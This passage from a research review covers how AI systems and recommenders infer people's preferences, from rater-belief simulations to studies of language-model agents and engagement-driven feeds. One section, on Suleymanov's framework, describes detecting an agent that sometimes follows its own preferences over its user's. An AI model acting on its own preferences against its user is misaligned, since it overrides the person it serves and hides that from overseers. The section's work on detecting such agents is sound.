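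To measure the effect of such mistakes, they simulated both the raters and the system. The system crosses a 7×7 grid with a goal and two cliffs, and a fixed share of its moves is random. Each rater assumes a value for this share, which may be wrong, and prefers paths that would suit a system with that share of random moves. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Share of random moves the rater assumes | Actual share 0% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 30% | Actual share 50% |
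|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters did best with correct beliefs at three of the four actual shares of random moves. At the fourth, 10%, raters who assumed no random moves did better than those who assumed the correct share. Overestimating the share often led to a larger loss than underestimating it. Raters who assumed 30% random moves lost 6.21 when the system made none, while raters who assumed none lost only 0.37 when the share was 30%. The loss also did not grow steadily with the size of the error. When half the moves were random, raters who assumed 10% lost more than those who assumed none.

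The same paper's human study tested only whether people's beliefs about a car affect which driving they prefer. One group first watched a video of a self-driving car obeying traffic laws, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The participants received no scoring rule, and the researchers didn't train a system on their answers, so the study can't measure regret.

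Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and analysed 138, with 46 in each of three groups. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was the more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the group that watched no video.

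The crash video lowered people's opinion of the car, judging by their written comments, but it may also have reminded them how much they care about safety. The study can't separate these two effects, and the difference matters to a developer. A false belief about the car calls for better information, whereas a stronger concern for safety may be something the system should learn.

### From assigned goals to people's own preferences

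An assigned goal makes regret measurable, but it also removes much of what makes preferences hard to infer. Every participant in the delivery game had the same goal, with a known dollar value for each event, so they didn't have to decide how much a delay matters compared with a scratched car. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people may be unable to weigh some of their values on one scale, but this problem can't arise when the researchers supply the scale.

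The stakes were also low, because Knox and colleagues paid every participant $5 and nobody had to live with the system's decisions. The researchers could remove people who failed a test of the rules, which left only about a third of those they recruited. No such test exists for someone's own preferences, because a person who seems to prefer the wrong holiday may want something the researcher hasn't thought of.

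The finding that people consider where a course of action leads is the most likely to carry over to other settings. Someone choosing between two half-finished journeys will surely care where each one has got to, whoever set the destination. The size of the loss is less likely to carry over, because it depended heavily on the map, the number of answers and which clips the researchers paired. The distinction between the models also matters little for most chatbot training, because people usually compare single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the models then make practically the same predictions. They expect the difference to matter more when people judge long conversations or tasks with many steps.

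Another objection to training raters is that it may bring their answers closer to the model by moving them away from what the raters want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This can work in principle, just as someone who switches from kilometres to miles can still describe the same road, provided the listener knows about the change.

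The reply is less convincing when the new rule leaves out something the person cares about. A passenger might enjoy a slow drive along the coast and still admit that the motorway would have been the better decision. The passenger would then choose the motorway when asked which route reflects better decision-making, and a system that treats this answer as a preference will never suggest the coast. The delivery game can't reveal this distortion because its scoring rule covers everything that counts in the game.

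Participants' opinions suggest that the risk depends on the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the trained groups how often they agreed with what they had been taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for shortfall and 4.2 for the reward sum, so people taught the reward sum often gave answers they didn't agree with. Teaching a rule that people already tend to follow is probably safer than teaching one that is merely convenient for the developer.

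A direct test would have to use preferences people already have. Researchers could train a random half of the raters, let a system choose something for each person based on their answers, and later ask everyone in plain words whether they would keep what it chose. If the trained half said they would keep fewer of the choices, the training would have made their answers easier to model but less useful as a guide to what they want.

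## AI systems that choose by people's own preferences

People who use a real assistant have their own goals rather than assigned ones. A language model that books a flight for someone has to infer what they want from their instructions, their past choices and assumptions about people. As with recorded choices, researchers don't know the person's true utility. They have to use a stand-in, such as the person's later choices or stated preferences, which limits what a study can show.

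### How rational language models expect people to be

A language model has no explicit model of human choice, but researchers can infer its implicit assumptions from its predictions. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They used 9,831 problems from a data set of over 13,000 risky choice problems, excluding those with hidden probabilities or no feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

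They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with a simple rule for rational choice, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value. The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | With people's actual choices | With the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
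| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always choose the option with the highest expected value, but people did so much less often. Without it, the predictions were noisier and did not closely match either people's choices or those options. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were closer to the choices humans had made.

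Some of the gap comes from the method. A model that reasoned gave one answer per problem, A or B, while the data record the share of people who chose each. If 60% chose A, even the best single answer, A, misses the true share by 40 points. But the models gave similar results when Liu and colleagues asked them directly for the share, so the method can't explain the whole gap.

In a second test, which is closer to preference inference, the models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Giving up two sweets to get it, for example, is stronger evidence than giving up one. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a system that assumes the logit model, and at 0.97 with the rankings of human judges. People also overestimate how rational others are, so a user who checks such an inference may well find it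 sensible even when it is wrong.

The study used other people's choices as a stand-in for true utility in the first test and other people's judgements in the second. Neither shows what the chooser valued, so the study can't measure how much utility a user would lose. Suppose someone turns down a gamble with the higher expected value. An assistant that takes the gamble for them helps if they misread the odds, but makes them worse off if they declined because they dislike risk.

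These models date from 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the correlations may not hold for current models.

### Showing choices or writing instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a practical question. Should users show an AI agent what they have chosen before, or write down what they want? The experiment had four steps:

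1. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. The participant wrote a prompt describing their preferences, with their earlier choices available on the screen.
3. One agent received the 13 choices and another received the prompt. Each agent predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.
4. The participant chose in the new pairs too, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents.

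Each participant's bonus depended on a lottery that either they or an agent had chosen, so a careless prompt could cost them money. The analysis covered 267 people.

| What the prediction was based on | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
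| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent with the past choices did better than the agent with the prompt (p < 0.001), but only by three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the harder problems or from those designed to reveal inconsistencies.

The economic model in the last row, which assumes expected utility with logit noise, did as well as the language model. Prospect theory, which allows for some well-known departures from expected utility, gave similar results, so a more realistic choice model made no visible difference to prediction in this experiment.

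Ellis and Huang attribute the weaker result for prompts mainly to people finding it hard to put their preferences into words. Participants' prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. The words "expected" and "value" appeared seven times more often in Claude's prompts. This resembles the assumption that Liu and colleagues found in older models, but Claude's prompts predicted participants' choices better than the participants' own prompts did.

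Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Many people prefer a smaller prize for certain to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second choice only divides both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory the preference should be the same. Each reversal of this general kind lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the prompt agent and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. The two agents did about equally well for participants with no reversals.

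Participants' later choices stand in for their true utility here, which creates three problems. One is that people make mistakes. If someone picks the lottery they prefer 80% of the time, an agent that knows their preferences perfectly will match only 80% of their choices. Its regret is zero, but it is scored as wrong on one decision in five.

The match rate also counts every disagreement equally. In the easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher expected value, the prompt agent disagreed with participants 5% of the time and the other agent 1%. Those errors probably reduce utility more than errors on pairs of similar value, so the prompt agent's extra regret may be larger than the average gap suggests.

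The third problem is that the later choices resemble one agent's information more than the other's. Someone might write "always take the better average" and then not do it. An agent that follows the prompt would then score lower than one that copies the person's habits, even if the person would endorse the first agent's decision.

Participants couldn't reliably tell which agent suited them. When asked to pick one to choose for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not significantly better than chance. The main results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4. But when the prompt and the user's record pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, so the two assistants could make different decisions for the same user given the same information.

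### Trust in an assistant's choices

People also have to decide whether to let an AI choose for them at all. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked 300 people to make several choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Rounded averages from four of the decisions show the pattern.

| Decision | People's choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
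|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100, who receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

People predicted GPT-4o's choices in nine decisions that they also made themselves. In all nine, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People also expected the model to resemble them personally. In the first gamble, they predicted that GPT-4o would bet about 0.37 tokens more for each extra token they bet themselves. Experience with AI tools didn't make the predictions more accurate.

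GPT-4o's bets also show that a model can choose for users by a different rule from the one it expects people to follow. A player who cared only about expected value would bet everything in both gambles, because each token bet returns an average of 1.05 tokens in the first and 1.25 in the second. GPT-4o, which had to answer without reasoning here, bet only 12% in the first and 62% in the second.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that this overconfidence can make a better AI harmful. Suppose the loss is the square of the distance from the right decision. A quick guess loses 1 on average. Studying the problem removes the loss but takes effort. The AI is always off by some distance, and the user believes it is off by only half as much.

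If the AI misses by 2.2, the user expects it to miss by half that, for a loss of 1.1² = 1.21, and sensibly doesn't use it. A new version misses by 1.8. The user expects a loss of 0.9² = 0.81 and hands over the decision whenever studying it would reduce utility by more than 0.81. The true loss is 1.8² = 3.24, more than three times the loss from guessing.

The loss in this example follows from the assumed utility. The experiment compared GPT-4o's decisions with the average human choice, and no participant bore the consequences of those decisions. The model also received no information about the user, so the results apply to a general-purpose assistant, not to one that has learned someone's preferences.

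### Whose preferences the agent follows

An agent may know what its user wants and still not act on it. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, separates two reasons why an agent's choices might match the user's. The agent may have similar preferences (alignment), or it may defer to the user's (compliance). In his model, the probability that the agent picks option x from a menu is

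α × (probability that the user picks x) + (1 − α) × (probability that the agent picks x for itself)

where α is the degree of compliance. Both probabilities follow the logit model, which Suleymanov writes by giving each option a positive weight and setting its probability to its share of the total weight.

An invented example shows how an analyst could detect a disobedient agent. The user gives weights of 8, 1 and 1 to options A, B and C, and the agent gives 1, 1 and 8. With α = 0.5, the agent picks A over B 69% of the time when only those two are available. When C is also available, it picks A 45% of the time, B 10% and C 45%. The odds of A to B rise from 2.3 to 4.5, although they would stay the same under either set of preferences alone. Suleymanov proves that in his model the odds can shift only if the agent's preferences differ from the user's and the agent sometimes follows its own and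 sometimes the user's.

With records of both the user's and the agent's choices, an analyst can calculate α and both sets of weights. With only the agent's choices and at least four options, the analyst can usually recover both sets of weights but can't tell which belongs to the user and which to the agent, so an agent that defers to the user 80% of the time looks the same as one that defers 20% of the time.

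This framework defines the user's true utility as whatever the logit model infers from their choices, which is a serious limit. If an agent faithfully copied a user who responds to decoys, its odds of choosing one option over another would shift with the menu. An analyst who saw only the agent's choices might conclude that the agent had preferences of its own. With a record of the user's choices, the analyst would see the mistake, because the user's odds would shift too. Suleymanov offers a theory without an experiment, so it is unknown how often real agents would mislead an analyst this way.

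### Right preferences, wrong menu

Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, analyse an agent that always picks the best option by a fixed ranking but may be wrong about which options are available. In their example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The agent interprets "economics" more broadly than the person does and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

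An agent can share a user's ranking exactly and still choose the option the user likes least. In a version of another of the paper's examples, with invented hotels, both rank Ash above Beech and Beech above Cedar. But the agent mixes up the listings, taking Ash for Beech, Beech for Cedar and Cedar for Ash. When it tries to book Ash, the hotel they both rank highest, it books Cedar instead.

| Hotels available | How the agent reads them | Agent's recommendation | Best for the user |
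|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Beech | Beech, Cedar | Beech | Ash |
| Beech, Cedar | Cedar, Ash | Ash, which is not available | Beech |
| Ash, Cedar | Beech, Ash | Ash | Ash |
| All three | All three | Ash | Ash |

The agent's recommendations never contradict one another about its ranking of the hotels, so a check for consistent preferences would not reveal the problem. A menu with only one hotel does reveal it, because the agent recommends Beech when given only Ash. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations from one-option menus reveal the misreading completely, as long as the agent sees one menu as part of another exactly when it really is.

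A weaker condition is that when the menu grows, the agent still considers every option it considered before. Its choices may then fit several rankings. Suppose it recommends y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one. It must have considered y both times, so it prefers x to y. Without such evidence, the agent's ranking of a pair of options remains undetermined. An agent can therefore agree with the user on every recommendation so far and still rank the options differently.

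Freedman and colleagues studied systems that were wrong about which options a person had when choosing. Here the error comes later, at the decision step, so even a perfect choice model would not prevent it. The theory takes the user's true ranking as given. A ranking doesn't show how much better Ash is than Beech, so the theory can identify a wrong recommendation but not the size of the regret.

The way a website presents its options can also affect an agent's choices. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and Singh found that language models were much more susceptible than people to default options, suggestions and highlighted information. Showing the models examples of human choices made them more humanlike but didn't remove the sensitivity. The study measured utility in points awarded by the task, so it can show that a model chose badly in the game but not what a shopper would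 lose. Still, an agent that had correctly inferred someone's preferences might buy the wrong product because the seller had preselected it.

### Recommenders and impulsive users

Recommender systems usually learn from clicks and viewing time instead of instructions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can harm users even when the platform's only goal is their welfare. The platform assumes that people keep watching because they want to. This choice model is misspecified if they sometimes watch on impulse.

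In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and each visit has two phases. At first the user still wants more, and each item has an average value of v. After each item, there is a probability q that this interest continues. Once it ends, the reflective side would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of drawing the impulsive side on to the next one. Time spent on an item could have produced a value of W elsewhere. On average,

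items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away. The numbers below are invented, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Probability p that an item draws the user on | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform raises p, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Visit length alone isn't enough to identify this problem, because visits of 14 items can also have a harmless cause. If p is 0 and the user's interest lasts longer, 14 items are worth 7 instead of 1.

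Content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that the platform should make p as low as possible. Suppose v = 1.5 + 0.9p. The best p for the user is about 0.67, which gives 12 items and a utility of 9. Visits are longest at p = 0.93, with about 23 items and a utility of 0. A platform that raised p from 0 towards 0.67 would help its users, but if it kept raising p until visits stopped getting longer, it would cause a regret of 9 per visit.

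The model assumes that only the reflective side's utility counts as true utility. If impulsive enjoyment also counted, the calculated loss would be smaller. Real losses could be larger than the model allows, because its users correctly predict whether a visit is worthwhile and so never do worse on average than staying away. Real users who misjudge this could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

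### Clicks that don't show how much people care

Optimising clicks can reduce utility even when the choice model is right. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, assume that users follow the logit model exactly. A platform shows two items per visit, and the user picks one or does something else. Every user gets a utility of 1 from popular items, apart from random variation. A fraction p of users love niche items and get a utility of (1 − p)/p from them, while the rest get −1.

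If one user in 100 is a fan, that user values niche items at 99. Replacing one of two popular items with a niche one would raise the fan's probability of picking something from 84% to nearly 100%, but lower it from 84% to 76% for the other 99 users. A platform that maximizes clicks therefore shows everyone two popular items. It never learns who the fans are, and it counts a click the same whether the user gains 1 or 99.

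Besbes and colleagues propose showing one item of each kind until the user's choices suggest that they aren't a fan. The table compares this policy with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans become extremely rare.

| Weight on the next visit relative to the current one | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
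| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The loss is small because the test is short. According to the paper's formulas, a user who isn't a fan sees about 1.1 mixed pages on average before the platform returns to popular items.

The gain depends heavily on the assumed utilities. Almost all of it goes to the few fans, and the rarer they are, the more each is assumed to gain. If one user in 100 were a fan but valued niche items at 10 instead of 99, the long-run increase in average utility would be about 4%, not 54%. The comparison also adds up utility across people, so a large gain for one person can outweigh small losses for many.

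Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with a wider range of tastes and a platform that didn't know how common each taste was. The same pattern appeared when few users liked niche items. The researchers again specified the utilities themselves, so these tests show that counting clicks can make users worse off, but not how much real users lose.

### A feed compared with what users say they want

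Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

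The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The differences below compare the tweets it chose with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their opponents | −0.17 |

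Users said they did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with tweets in chronological order. Whether the algorithm was an improvement therefore depends on whether it is judged by users' behaviour or by what they said about political tweets.

The study uses stated preference as a proxy for utility, which has its own weaknesses. Some participants may have said they wanted less angry politics because they thought they should. Participants also judged tweets one at a time in a survey, not while scrolling through a feed. They were paid volunteers in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week, so the sample excluded people who had given up on the platform.

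The comparison doesn't measure regret either, because the most recent tweets aren't the best possible feed. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the collected tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have reinforced people's existing views. This feed can't serve as an independent benchmark for satisfaction, because the researchers selected its tweets using the same answers that would measure satisfaction.

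### Measuring utility without a true value

A measure used as a stand-in for utility tends to favour systems that learn from similar data. Judging systems by people's later choices favours an agent that copies their earlier choices, and judging by survey answers favours a feed built from survey answers. Researchers can therefore pick the system with the higher regret.

In a variant of the holiday-flat example, flat A is slightly better than before, with a true utility of 6.2 against 6 for flat B. The decoy is still on the page, and the person picks B 55% of the time, A 43% and the decoy 2%. An agent that always books B matches 55% of later choices and causes a regret of 0.2, while one that always books A matches only 43% and causes no regret. More data would not help, because the decoy influences later choices in the same way as earlier ones. Researchers could remove the decoy from the later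 choices, but only if they already suspected its influence.

Satisfaction ratings avoid this problem but make it hard to measure the size of a loss. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticises recommender research for treating star ratings as evenly spaced, when they show only an order. Suppose one film gets three stars from both members of a couple, and another gets five from one and one from the other. The averages are equal, but the second film is the better choice for the couple if the step from three stars to five is worth more than the step from one to three. Regret depends on the relative size of these steps, which the ratings don't show.

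Another approach treats value as a hidden quantity that influences several signals at once. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used it in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* to estimate value for millions of Twitter users. The designer must state what should count as value before estimating it, which makes the assumption visible. Otherwise, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, the same clicks could support several conclusions about what users value. The researchers had no true value to compare with, so they had to judge qualitatively how well their estimates captured the intended idea of value.
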